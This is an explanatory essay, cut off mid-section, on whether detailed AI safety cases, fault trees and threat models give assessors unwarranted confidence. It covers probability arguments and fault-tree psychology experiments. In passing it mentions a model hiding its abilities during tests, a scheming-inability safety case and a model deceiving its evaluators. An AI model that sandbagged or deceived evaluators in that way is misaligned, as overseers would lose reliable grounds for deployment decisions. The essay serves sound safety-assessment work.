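# Do more detailed safety arguments create unwarranted confidence in AI deployment?

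## Safety arguments, detail and warranted confidence

An organisation that wants to use a hazardous system usually has to explain in writing why it is safe enough. Nuclear operators, aircraft makers and railways have done so for decades. Companies that build the most capable AI models now do so too before deployment, when a model becomes available to its users. Here, *safety argument* means any written reasoning that a system is safe enough to use. The *assessor* is the person who must decide whether the argument justifies deployment, such as a regulator or a company's chief executive.

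Longer safety arguments look more careful, and often are. But their detail may also give an assessor *unwarranted confidence*, meaning more confidence in safety than the evidence supports, because the detail itself feels like proof. Detail could instead reduce unwarranted confidence, since setting out every step gives critics more places to find a mistake.

### Safety cases, fault trees and threat models

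The most formal kind of safety argument is the *safety case*, which sets out a top-level claim about a specified system and setting, the claims that support it and the evidence for those claims. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough", for instance as less than one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people. The arguments explain why the evidence shows that the system meets the objectives, and the scope states the conditions under which the case holds. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the case shows otherwise, so a list of the good practices a developer followed is not enough.

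*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows what such a case might look like for cyberattacks. A much shorter version, for an imaginary model M, could run as follows.

- Top claim: M, offered as a monitored online service, does not let a person without technical training attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice.
- Supporting claim: M cannot find security flaws at an apprentice's level.
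- Supporting claim: M cannot exploit known flaws at an apprentice's level.
- Evidence: on a set of hacking exercises for each skill, M scored below apprentices who attempted the same exercises.
- Assumption: the exercises resemble real attacks closely enough for the scores to carry over.

The argument uses two kinds of step. Going from the top claim to the supporting claims is a decomposition, which is valid only if finding flaws and exploiting them are all that an attacker needs. Going from "M cannot find flaws" to "M did badly at the exercises" is a substitution of a test for the real world, and it relies on the assumption. A critic can attach a *defeater*, a stated reason for doubt, to any claim, piece of evidence or step. For example, perhaps the testers prompted M clumsily and a patient criminal would get more out of it. The argument as a whole is an *inability argument* because it bases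 safety on the model's lack of the capabilities needed to cause the harm.

A *fault tree* starts from the other end, with the failure. It is a diagram that breaks a failure into the combinations of events that could cause it. Engineers first used one in 1961, on a missile launch control system, according to Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*. The failure sits at the top, basic events such as a broken sensor sit at the bottom, and gates connect them. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur; for an OR gate, one input is enough. If events A and B are independent, the probabilities follow directly:

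P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

Jahanian's worked example is an industrial safety device with two paths for detecting a hazard and two valves for containing it. The device fails if both paths fail or both valves fail. Each valve has a probability of about 0.0066 of being out of action, so the probability that both are is about 0.000043. The probability that the whole device fails is 0.000045, so the valves account for nearly all of it. This calculation assumes that the parts fail independently. If a shared cause, such as the same botched maintenance, disabled the second valve in one of every ten cases where the first had failed, the probability of losing both would be 0.00066, about fifteen times higher. An analyst who modelled the sensors in ten times as much detail would still not learn whether the valves fail together.

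A *threat model* describes who or what could cause harm, and by what steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the term only for cases with a human attacker and "risk models" for the rest, but this section uses the wider sense for convenience. In a threat-model walkthrough, the analyst follows one route to harm from beginning to end. For example, a novice criminal might ask M to find a flaw in a water company's software, then write code that exploits it, then help him move through the company's network until he can interrupt supply. At each stage the analyst asks how much M helps and what would stop the criminal. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a version with a numerical estimate for every step.

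Developers widely use threat models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the common ones as biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Outsiders sometimes ask for more detail than developers provide. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that Meta identify the individual steps of each pathway to harm more precisely, possibly with fault trees.

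### Why safety cases came to AI

The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Until then, regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly told companies which design rules to follow. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that companies could obey the rules without thinking hard about whether the whole plant was safe. The safety case made companies responsible for thinking that through.

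The same reasoning appeals to people who work on AI, because the technology changes too fast for fixed rules and developers know far more about their models than any regulator does. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) proposed a framework for advanced AI. The British government's AI Security Institute took up the idea the same year, and its *Safety cases at AISI* announced projects to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any then in existence. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their company-wide safety policies, and Google DeepMind has since produced a safety case that *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines.

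Advocates of written safety arguments mainly expect them to be easier to criticise than reasoning kept in someone's head. Buhl and colleagues argue that AI developers already make safety arguments implicitly whenever they publish test results and then release the model, and that spelling the argument out would expose its gaps. It would also let people who disagree point to the step they dispute, and let a developer see what else fails when one safeguard stops working. Goemans and colleagues concede that some claims in their template could prove false, but they still expect it to make reasoning more rigorous, which they say can improve the confidence of developers, governments and the public. Advocates therefore hope for some increase in confidence, and the dispute is about whether that increase is warranted.

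In one small example, explicit reasoning has already helped reviewers find a gap in a safety argument. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, noticed that the cyber template gives evidence for its claim that the system poses no risk of novel kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. They could hardly have spotted this gap in a bare table of test scores. They also warn about "paper safety", their field's term for safety cases that become a bureaucratic exercise and rubber-stamp a decision.

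Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics in other industries say safety cases give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues also acknowledge, on behalf of the AI Security Institute, that no one yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for an advanced AI model. The simplest safety cases, which argue that a model is incapable of causing serious harm, are becoming harder to make. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. A developer in that position can no longer argue only that its model is incapable. It has to argue that the safeguards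 will hold, which takes a longer argument with more steps.

### Three meanings of "detail"

People may call a safety argument detailed because it contains more evidence, breaks its reasoning into smaller steps, or has more text. An assessor should react quite differently to each.

More evidence means new facts about the system. For example, the testers put M through another set of exercises, or pay professional hackers to see what they can do with it. Good results should raise the assessor's confidence, and bad results should lower it.

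A finer breakdown divides the same reasoning into smaller steps. Suppose the author replaces "M cannot find security flaws" with separate claims about websites, operating systems, phone apps and industrial controllers, and supports all four with the old test score. This adds no evidence about M, so an assessor who already followed the reasoning has no reason to be more confident. She may well become less confident, because the separate claim about industrial controllers lets her check the test exercises and find that none of them involved one. When the top claim is about critical infrastructure, that gap is important and should lower her confidence.

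Additional text, such as background, diagrams, restatement or a history of hacking competitions, should not by itself change confidence. Whether a passage counts as evidence or only as additional text depends on what its reader already knew. If an assessor learns from a longer account of the testing that M got only one attempt at each exercise, that is new information bearing on safety, even if the developer already knew it.

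In real safety cases, more tests, finer steps of reasoning and more words nearly always occur together. A 300-page case will tend to have more of all three than a 30-page one. An assessor who trusts long safety cases more than short ones may therefore be right on average, so this preference alone is not evidence of a mistake.

### A question an experiment can answer

To separate them, a study must hold the evidence fixed, vary the breakdown or the amount of text, and compare assessors' confidence with the truth. That comparison should measure both *calibration*, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the judgements turn out right, and *discrimination*, which is the ability to give higher confidence to true claims than to false ones.

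Imagine ten safety claims, six of them true and four false, and four assessors who state their confidence in each.

| Assessor | Confidence in each of the six true claims | Confidence in each of the four false claims | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| C | 95% | 75% | 87% |
| D | 80% | 30% | 60% |

Assessor A is perfectly calibrated, since exactly six in ten of the claims rated at 60% are true, but A's ratings don't show which six. B's ratings don't separate true claims from false ones either, and B is overconfident by 30 percentage points. C is overconfident by 27 points but separates true claims from false ones perfectly, so a regulator who knew C's habits could approve every claim C rated above 90% and make no mistakes. D's average rating matches the share of claims that are true, and D also separates true claims from false ones.

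If extra detail makes people more confident in false safety claims as well as true ones, the worry about unwarranted confidence is justified. If it makes them more confident only in the true claims, the advocates of detail are right. Confidence in the true claims goes up in both cases, so an experiment has to include false claims too, because an experimenter who showed people only sound arguments would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

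Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, point out that a person can be highly confident overall and still be poor at telling their correct judgments from their incorrect ones. They add that several popular correlation measures fail to separate this ability from overall confidence, because the measures shift when someone merely becomes more or less confident in all their judgments.

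An experiment on mock fingerprint examiners illustrates the method, although it tested a change of procedure rather than the effect of detail. Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, had 347 undergraduates compare crime-scene prints either with a suspect's print alone or with a line-up of the suspect's print and three prints known not to match. Participants who picked one of those three learned of the error at once. The researchers expected this feedback to reduce overconfidence, but in judgements that two prints matched, confidence exceeded accuracy by 28 percentage points with the line-up and by less than one point without it. The groups did not differ significantly in their ability to tell matching prints from non-matching ones. A programming error had given them slightly different wording for the confidence scale,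 which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable. Still, a safeguard that seemed sensible made calibration worse, and the researchers could detect this only because they knew which prints matched.

Assessors of AI models lack that record. One would expect a year without a catastrophe if the safety argument was sound, but luck would often produce the same result if it was unsound. Experimenters therefore have to substitute questions whose answers they know, or arguments in which they have planted a flaw.

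### Authors and assessors

Detail may also affect the person who writes it. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes or wants to show, and to interpret evidence in its favour. Writing a safety case invites this bias. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that researchers who set out to write a safety case approach the work as an argument that the model is safe, and that the pressure to do so is worse if the company would release the model anyway. The essay proposes "risk reports" instead, which would collect the strongest arguments on both sides.

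It also gives the main reply, which is that developers should carry the burden of proof, and that a company that only has to report evidence of risk benefits from not looking for any. A reader commenting on the essay doubts that renaming the document would change what employees dare to write. None of them offers measurements. The point about incentives is plausible, but the size of the effect on authors will be unknown until someone studies it.

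People tend to be too optimistic about their own projects. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports scientists' forecasts for trials they were running. On average, they gave a 60% chance of a positive main result, but 43% of the trials had one. They gave a 72% chance of finishing on time, but only 13% did. Their forecasts still distinguished moderately well between trials that had a positive main result and trials that didn't. A successful trial had roughly a 77% chance of having received a higher forecast than an unsuccessful one, compared with 50% for guessing.

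The assessor usually sees the argument only once it is finished. Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which a developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a decision-maker then receives it, though the same body may both review and decide. They consider a capable reviewer essential for catching errors and confirmation bias, citing sources including the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006. Reviewers have no settled method for judging how much confidence a safety case warrants. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 practitioners and found a gap between the published methods for making this judgment and what practitioners need.

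The two effects can compound. If a biased author leaves out an unfavourable test result, the assessor sees a one-sided selection of the evidence. Even an assessor who isn't swayed by length or polish will be overconfident unless she allows for what the author may have omitted. An experiment that gives every participant the same evidence cannot detect this problem, because the omission happens before the assessor starts to read.

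## What probability theory says extra detail should do to confidence

Probability theory provides a standard for judging whether real assessors react too strongly to detail, if we treat confidence as the probability an assessor gives to a claim. *Doubt* is the remaining probability, so 95% confidence leaves 5% doubt. Breaking a claim into finer pieces can be useful even though it adds no evidence, because it can reveal that an assessor's beliefs about the pieces are inconsistent with her belief about the whole.

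### Chains of steps

In many safety arguments, every step has to hold. If there are 20 independent steps and the assessor is 95% sure of each, the probability that they all hold is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so the argument probably contains a mistake even though she finds each step convincing. If she is 99% sure of each step, the probability that they all hold is about 0.82.

Steps are rarely independent, but the exact rule doesn't require it. The rule multiplies the probability of each step given that the earlier ones hold:

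P(all hold) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given 1) × P(step 3, given 1 and 2) × …

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) apply this to an AI example by Barrett and colleagues, in which a developer claims it would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. Monitoring has to detect any new kind of cyberattack within a day (48% confidence), staff have to update the safety case within five days of that (81%), and the company has to take the system offline within a day of the safety case failing (56%). Confidence that all three will happen is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or 22%.

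An assessor who doesn't know how the steps depend on one another can still set an upper limit on the total doubt. It is at most the sum of the doubts about each step, and it is smaller if steps can fail together. For 20 steps at 99% confidence each, the doubts add up to 20%, so she can be at least 80% confident in the whole argument, close to the 82% for independent steps. For 20 steps at 95%, the doubts add up to 100%, so the guaranteed minimum is zero. The correct figure could then be anywhere from zero to 95%, and it is 95% if the steps either all hold or all fail.

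These calculations seem to imply that a more detailed argument always deserves less confidence. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) illustrates this with an argument in which each claim rests on four others. If the assessor is 99% sure of each claim at the bottom, her confidence is 0.96 one level up, 0.85 at the second level, just over 0.5 at the third and less than 0.08 at the fourth. The paper responds that detail is not all that changes when an argument grows, since a different argument may need different evidence and may justify its steps better.

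Another, simpler reply is that smaller claims are usually easier to be sure of. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the imaginary model M cannot find security flaws, then divides that claim into ten independent claims, one for each of ten kinds of software. To be consistent, she needs an average confidence of about 99.5% in each. If she can honestly give each only 99%, the ten together come to 90%, and if she can give only 95%, they come to 60%. Either way, her beliefs conflict. She may have been overconfident about the whole claim, or people may give probabilities that are too low when asked about small pieces. Probability theory doesn't determine which figure she should change.

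A system can still be safe when the argument for its safety contains a mistake. Suppose a 20-step argument has a 36% chance of being sound, a sound argument would guarantee safety, and the assessor thinks the system has a 90% chance of being safe even if the argument fails. Her confidence in safety should then be 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.9, or 94%. If she instead thinks the system has only a 50% chance of being safe when the argument fails, her confidence should be 68%. A regulator who puts the burden of proof on the developer might sensibly count only the 36%, but that figure isn't an estimate of how likely the system is to be safe.

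### Parallel lines of argument

A developer can also add detail by giving a second argument for the same claim. One argument might rest on M's low scores in hacking exercises, and another on a trial in which novices who used M attacked a practice network no more successfully than novices who didn't. If either argument would be enough on its own, the claim loses its support only when both fail. If each has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%.

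Now suppose half of each line's doubt comes from an assumption they share, for example that M was not hiding its abilities during either study. That assumption fails 5% of the time and takes both lines with it. For each line to keep its overall 10% chance of failing, it must fail for reasons of its own in about 5.3% of the remaining cases. The probability that both fail is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053 ≈ 0.053

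or 5.3%, about five times the figure for independent lines. A third line with the same weakness would reduce this only to just over 5%, and no number of further lines could bring it below 5%. The developer would do better to spend the money on checking the assumption.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, analyse a fuller case. Two lines of argument, which engineers call "legs", support the claim that a piece of safety software fails less than once in every thousand times it has to act. One leg is a run of 4,602 tests without a failure. The other is a formal verification that the software matches its specification, the document that sets out what it should do. The tests prove little if the *oracle*, the means of deciding whether each test result is correct, is wrong, and the verification proves little if the specification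 is wrong. Someone who misunderstood the software's purpose could easily have got both the oracle and the specification wrong.

In one of their examples, each leg alone leaves the assessor with 12% doubt, and the two together leave 4.5%. The second leg is clearly worth having, but an assessor who multiplied the doubts as if the legs were independent would get 1.4% and be overconfident.

The size of the benefit depends heavily on how the assessor thinks the possible errors are linked. In another example, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. If she is sure the oracle would be right even if the specification is wrong, both legs together leave a doubt of about 0.02%. If she is sure the oracle would be wrong too, they leave 9.8%, although the test and verification results are the same. Two competent assessors could differ this much about the same two-legged safety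 case without either making an arithmetic mistake.

### When good results should lower confidence

Evidence should raise confidence in a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. Passing a test usually meets this condition, but Littlewood and Wright found cases where it doesn't.

In the most striking case, an assessor starts out 99.6% confident that the software meets the claim. She then sees 17,921 tests without a failure, and her confidence should fall to 67%. She expected good software of this kind to fail about once in 2,500 uses, which is well within the claimed limit but would produce around seven failures in that many tests. Zero failures is therefore surprising, and a broken oracle that misses failures would explain it. Her probability that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47%. She also believes that a wrong oracle and a wrong specification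 tend to occur together, and that software built to a wrong specification would be very unreliable, so her confidence in the software falls too.

The same thing can happen when a developer adds a second leg. In another example, the assessor starts out 80% confident. Successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would raise it to 99.96%. With both, she should be only 96.7% confident, less than with the tests alone. She believes that hardly any software is perfect, and that imperfect software almost never passes verification against a correct specification. Littlewood and Wright also assume that software always passes against an incorrect one. A pass therefore raises the probability she gives to the specification being wrong, from about one in 2,400 after the tests alone to one in 27.

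A good result can lower confidence in this way only if it is more probable when the yardstick is broken than when the system is acceptable, and if a broken yardstick is a sign of a worse system. Whether this can happen also depends on the claim. Littlewood and Wright prove that failure-free tests cannot lower confidence that the software *never* fails, because perfect software would be certain to pass them. They also found no case in which adding tests to a successful verification reduced confidence.

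They doubt that real experts would hold some of the beliefs in these examples, such as near-certainty that a specification is correct, and say their results don't show whether the problem arises in practice. Still, the reasoning is familiar. If M scored zero on 200 hacking exercises, and much weaker models usually solved a few of them, a sensible assessor would check whether the testing software was working before concluding that M was harmless.

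### Flaws in the argument itself

Some safety arguments end in a very small number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a number is the probability of catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". Their example is a report that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is:

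P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the model until it gave one in a trillion would therefore barely change the overall risk, but it would halve if a second team checked the work and halved the chance of a flaw.

A 0.1% chance of a flaw seems reasonable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and they point out that many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine a paper by physicists on whether a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. The physicists used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion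 per year. Even if each step had only a one in ten thousand chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

That argument turned out to have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth and Moon having survived billions of years of natural collisions, but nobody could have observed a world in which the Earth had not survived. Two researchers, Tegmark and Bostrom, noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the calculation and found a lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion held even though the argument for it was unsound.

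Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation, because careful work on one kind does little to reduce the others. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the explosion was about two to four times as powerful as they had predicted. More precise calculations with the same model would not have fixed the prediction. A separate argument that relies on different physics can help. Ord and colleagues praise a later study of the Large Hadron Collider for offering three arguments against danger from black holes, each designed to hold if the previous one failed.

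One objection is that uncertainty about an argument could just as well mean the risk is lower than claimed. They answer that when the claimed risk is one in a billion, almost any other figure would be higher. They also accept that their own argument might be flawed, but even someone who gave it only a 10% chance of being right would have to raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

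Ord and colleagues call P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails, the hardest term to estimate, and their figure of one in a thousand is an illustration. If the right figure were one in a million, the overall risk in the example would be only two in a billion. Their method is therefore better for showing what a safety case has to establish than for estimating risk. Buhl and colleagues give a yearly risk below one in ten million as an example of an objective. If an AI safety case has a 1% chance of being flawed, the developer can meet that objective only if the yearly risk would be below one in 100,000 even with the flaw. The developer would need a reason to believe this that doesn't depend on the safety case.

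The correction hardly matters for larger risks. An argument that puts the risk at 10% might need correcting to 10.001%, which would not change anyone's decision.

### Scores that combine the evidence

Since assessors can't easily do such calculations in their heads, engineers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in a whole safety case from ratings of its parts. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve of these techniques for NASA. They reproduced the inventors' own examples where they could, then altered them to see whether the answers still made sense. They found a counterexample for nine of the twelve. Two of the others had no worked example to reproduce, and the example for the last one wasn't suited to this test.

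Six techniques let good evidence hide missing or contrary evidence. One of them, by Ayoub and colleagues, asks the assessor to rate how sufficient the evidence is for each hazard, then averages the ratings. Graydon and Holloway gave it a system with 21 hazards. Engineers had ruled out 20 of them by mathematical proof, each with a rating of 0.800, and the evidence on the last one earned 0.815. The average is 0.801. They then supposed that someone had entered the wrong premises into the program that checked one of the proofs, so that its rating fell to 0.050:

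(19 × 0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

The score barely changes, even though there is now almost no evidence that one of the hazards is under control. In another version, operating records show that the last hazard occurs far more often than the safety limit allows, and the score is still 0.777. Someone using the technique would accept the system in both cases.

Three techniques gave answers that depended on how the analyst divided up the hazards. Graydon and Holloway kept the faulty proof but described the 19 well-evidenced hazards as one large hazard, leaving three in all. Nothing about the system or the evidence had changed. They print a new score of 0.079 and conclude that the technique would now reject the system. That figure is a slip, which comes from dividing by 21 when only three hazards remain. The correct average is

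(0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815) / 3 = 0.555

and the technique would probably still accept the system. Their counterexample is weaker than they believed, but it still works. Read in the other direction, it shows how detail alone could produce unwarranted confidence. A developer who divided one well-evidenced hazard into 19 would raise the score from 0.555 to 0.765 without doing a single new test.

Techniques that multiply have the opposite fault. One by Cyra and Górski gives "very low confidence" that a system is safe when an assessor is certain that engineers have dealt with four of its 20 hazards, has very high confidence about 13 and has high confidence about the other three. It gives the same result when she is certain about 19 hazards and has almost no evidence on the twentieth, so a regulator who relied on the score would have to accept both systems or reject both.

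Another technique, by Zhao and colleagues, gave almost no weight to whether the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%.

A counterexample shows that a technique can go wrong, not that it usually does. Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that an imperfect technique might still beat unaided judgement, but they argue that its inventors must show that it does. The inventors had offered only worked examples, one experiment with students and one survey of experts, and Graydon and Holloway found neither the experiment nor the survey convincing.

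### A method that asks how the claims fit together

Bloomfield and Rushby set out a new method in December 2025, partly in response to this review. They had previously recommended either multiplying confidence or adding up doubts up through the argument. They no longer recommend either for general use, because both always give very low confidence in the top claim and take little account of how the argument works.

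In the new method, the assessor checks that the claims logically support the conclusion and resolves any defeaters before calculating confidence. She chooses a formula for each step according to how its supporting claims relate to one another, and this choice greatly affects the result. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with three supporting claims that have confidence of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

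| How the three claims fit together | Calculation | Resulting confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and their dependence is unknown | Add the doubts | At least 0.55 |
| Each builds on the ones before | Multiply, using 0.89 and 0.95 for the later claims, given the earlier ones | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk (50%, 30% and 20%) | Average, weighted by share | 0.865 |
| Each supports the same conclusion, but they overlap completely | Take the highest | 0.90 |
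| Each supports the same conclusion, for independent reasons | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

The assessor then multiplies the result by her confidence in the conditions that the step relies on, such as the hazard list being complete. This corrects the fault in Zhao and colleagues' technique. If she is 90% confident that engineers have dealt with the listed hazards and 85% confident that the list is complete, the product is 76.5%, and it approaches zero as her confidence in the list does.

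To keep bad evidence from being hidden, Bloomfield and Rushby require an assessor to accept every claim as true before calculating confidence. They concede that their formulas, like most others, are not very sensitive to one weak claim among many, so the faulty proof would still barely lower the average. But an assessor who rated that proof at 0.050 could not accept the claim it supports, and would have to get the problem fixed before calculating anything. The rule works for a glaring failure but helps less with a claim that she accepts without being very sure of it, although Bloomfield and Rushby expect assessors to notice such claims from the numbers.

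Bloomfield and Rushby's answer on dividing up hazards is less convincing. They consider two claims held with 95% and 50% confidence, for a simple average of 72.5%. Replacing the stronger claim with ten smaller ones at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived because arguments usually divide in natural places, and they say confidence in each smaller claim would be lower. But a developer who wants approval has a reason to look for convenient divisions. The weighted formula in their own method gives a better answer. If the original claim covered half the risk, its ten parts should each cover a twentieth of the risk, and the result stays at 72.5% however finely the claim is divided. This works only if the assessor sets the weights by risk instead of counting claims.

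The method can also produce too little confidence. In one example, tests give 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated analysis of the code gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by 90% confidence that the two lines of evidence are adequately diverse and independent, which leaves about 89.5%, less than the tests gave alone. Unlike in Littlewood and Wright's examples, no surprising result explains the drop. It happens because the calculation counts confidence as zero if the lines overlap, although the tests would still give 95%.

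Bloomfield and Rushby's method improves on the techniques that Graydon and Holloway criticised, mainly because it makes the assessor say why an argument has several parts before combining them. They support it with derivations and worked examples, not with a trial. No one has tested whether assessors would choose the right formula, or whether their confidence would then be better calibrated.

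## Experiments on fault trees and detailed scenarios

Most assessors base their confidence on the impression they form while reading the argument, rather than calculating it with a formula. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how detail changes such impressions. People react strongly to some kinds of detail and hardly at all to others, and detail about hazards can even make them more worried.

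### The car that fails to start

In the best-known experiment, from 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked college students and garage mechanics why a car might fail to start (*Fault Trees*, reprinted in 2012). Their full fault tree listed specific faults under six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh branch covered "all other problems".

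*Facts vs. Fears*, a later paper by the same three researchers (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), gives the instructions and main figures. Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car would not start. They estimated how many of those delays each branch caused, with the numbers adding up to 100. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the named branches probably did not cover everything. Ninety-three students saw the full tree, 29 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches.

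Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of the delays to "all other problems" and 39.0% to starting, ignition and mischief together. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8% to "all other problems", since that category covered everything missing from the diagram, but they attributed 14.0% to it.

That is close to what they would have given "all other problems" if they had forgotten the missing causes altogether and kept the remaining branches in the same proportions as the students with the full tree.

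7.8 / (26.4 + 19.3 + 7.6 + 7.8) = 12.8%

where the other three figures are for the battery, the fuel system and the engine. The same calculation gives 43.2% for the battery, which is exactly the average that these students gave. The table repeats it for the other groups.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches missing | "All other problems" if they forgot the missing causes | What they gave | If they fully allowed for the missing causes |
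|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics made about a third of the adjustment they should have made, while students with the same tree made about 4% of it. The difference could be partly luck, because only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the shortened one. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, supports it, reporting that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still didn't adjust completely. An expert assessor probably has some protection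 against an incomplete fault tree, but not enough to rely on.

These figures don't measure how often batteries or ignition systems stop cars from starting. The "correct" share for each shortened tree comes from people who saw the full one, and seeing a branch may have made them overestimate its share. The experiment therefore establishes that people's answers depend on what the diagram includes, but not which group was closer to the truth.

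Fischhoff and colleagues also varied the amount of detail, either across the whole tree or in only some of its branches, and found small effects. People who saw a branch's name without the faults beneath it could estimate quite accurately how troublesome it would look with all the faults listed. This result counts against any simple claim that detail misleads, because if detail were persuasive in itself, the branches with long lists of faults should have gained a much larger share. However, cars may be a favourable case, since most adults can guess what "battery" covers. An assessor who reads only "M deceives its evaluators" may have little idea what that could involve.

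Splitting a branch had a larger effect. When a set of faults appeared as two branches instead of one, for example with the ignition branch divided into an ignition system and a distribution system, people attributed about 30% more of the failures to it. A set that would have received 20% as one branch would receive about 26% as two. Some of the scoring techniques that Graydon and Holloway reviewed also produced results that depended on how the analyst divided up the hazards, so using a formula may repeat this mistake.

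Participants in this task divided up failures that had already happened, without judging whether a car was reliable or safe. Their shares had to total 100 whatever the diagram looked like, so a larger share for ignition meant a smaller one for something else. Slovic and colleagues also describe a second study, which asked how likely a car was to fail to start from any cause. People who saw a shortened tree judged this less likely than people who saw the full tree did, so a developer who wanted to reassure an assessor would do better with a short list of hazards than with a long one.

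### Why people overlook missing causes

Fischhoff and colleagues' results fit what psychologists call *availability*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A cause that isn't listed comes to mind less easily, so it seems rarer.

Two explanations are less worrying. One is ambiguity about where a cause belongs. A driver who sees no ignition branch might count worn spark plugs as an engine problem rather than forget them. The other is credibility, since a reader may assume that whoever drew the tree included all the important causes. If that assumption is right, a low figure for "all other problems" is sensible.

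Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested all three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. They varied the credibility of the story accompanying the tree, and separately observed how people thought of causes and sorted them into categories. Availability was a broad threat to people's estimates. Ambiguity made the estimates worse wherever a tree's designer could not eliminate it. Credibility explained none of the underestimate, although people had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree should look like.

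The result on credibility may not carry over to real safety cases. An assessor who knows that a developer's specialists spent months on a hazard list has more reason to trust it than a volunteer has to trust a psychologist's diagram, so she may give even less weight to what is missing. How much she should trust the list depends on how hard the specialists looked for hazards, which she can't judge from the list alone.

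If people overlook causes because they don't come to mind, trying to think of more should help. Dubé-Rioux and Russo studied the bias among managers in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988) and found that asking people to come up with further causes reduced it. An assessor could do this by listing every way she can think of that M could cause harm before she reads the developer's list.

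### Stories that seem likelier than their parts

Unlike a list of hazards, a threat-model walkthrough describes a series of events that must all happen, so adding an event can never make the series more probable. Such a combination of events is a *conjunction*, and people commit the *conjunction fallacy* when they judge a conjunction to be more probable than one of its parts.

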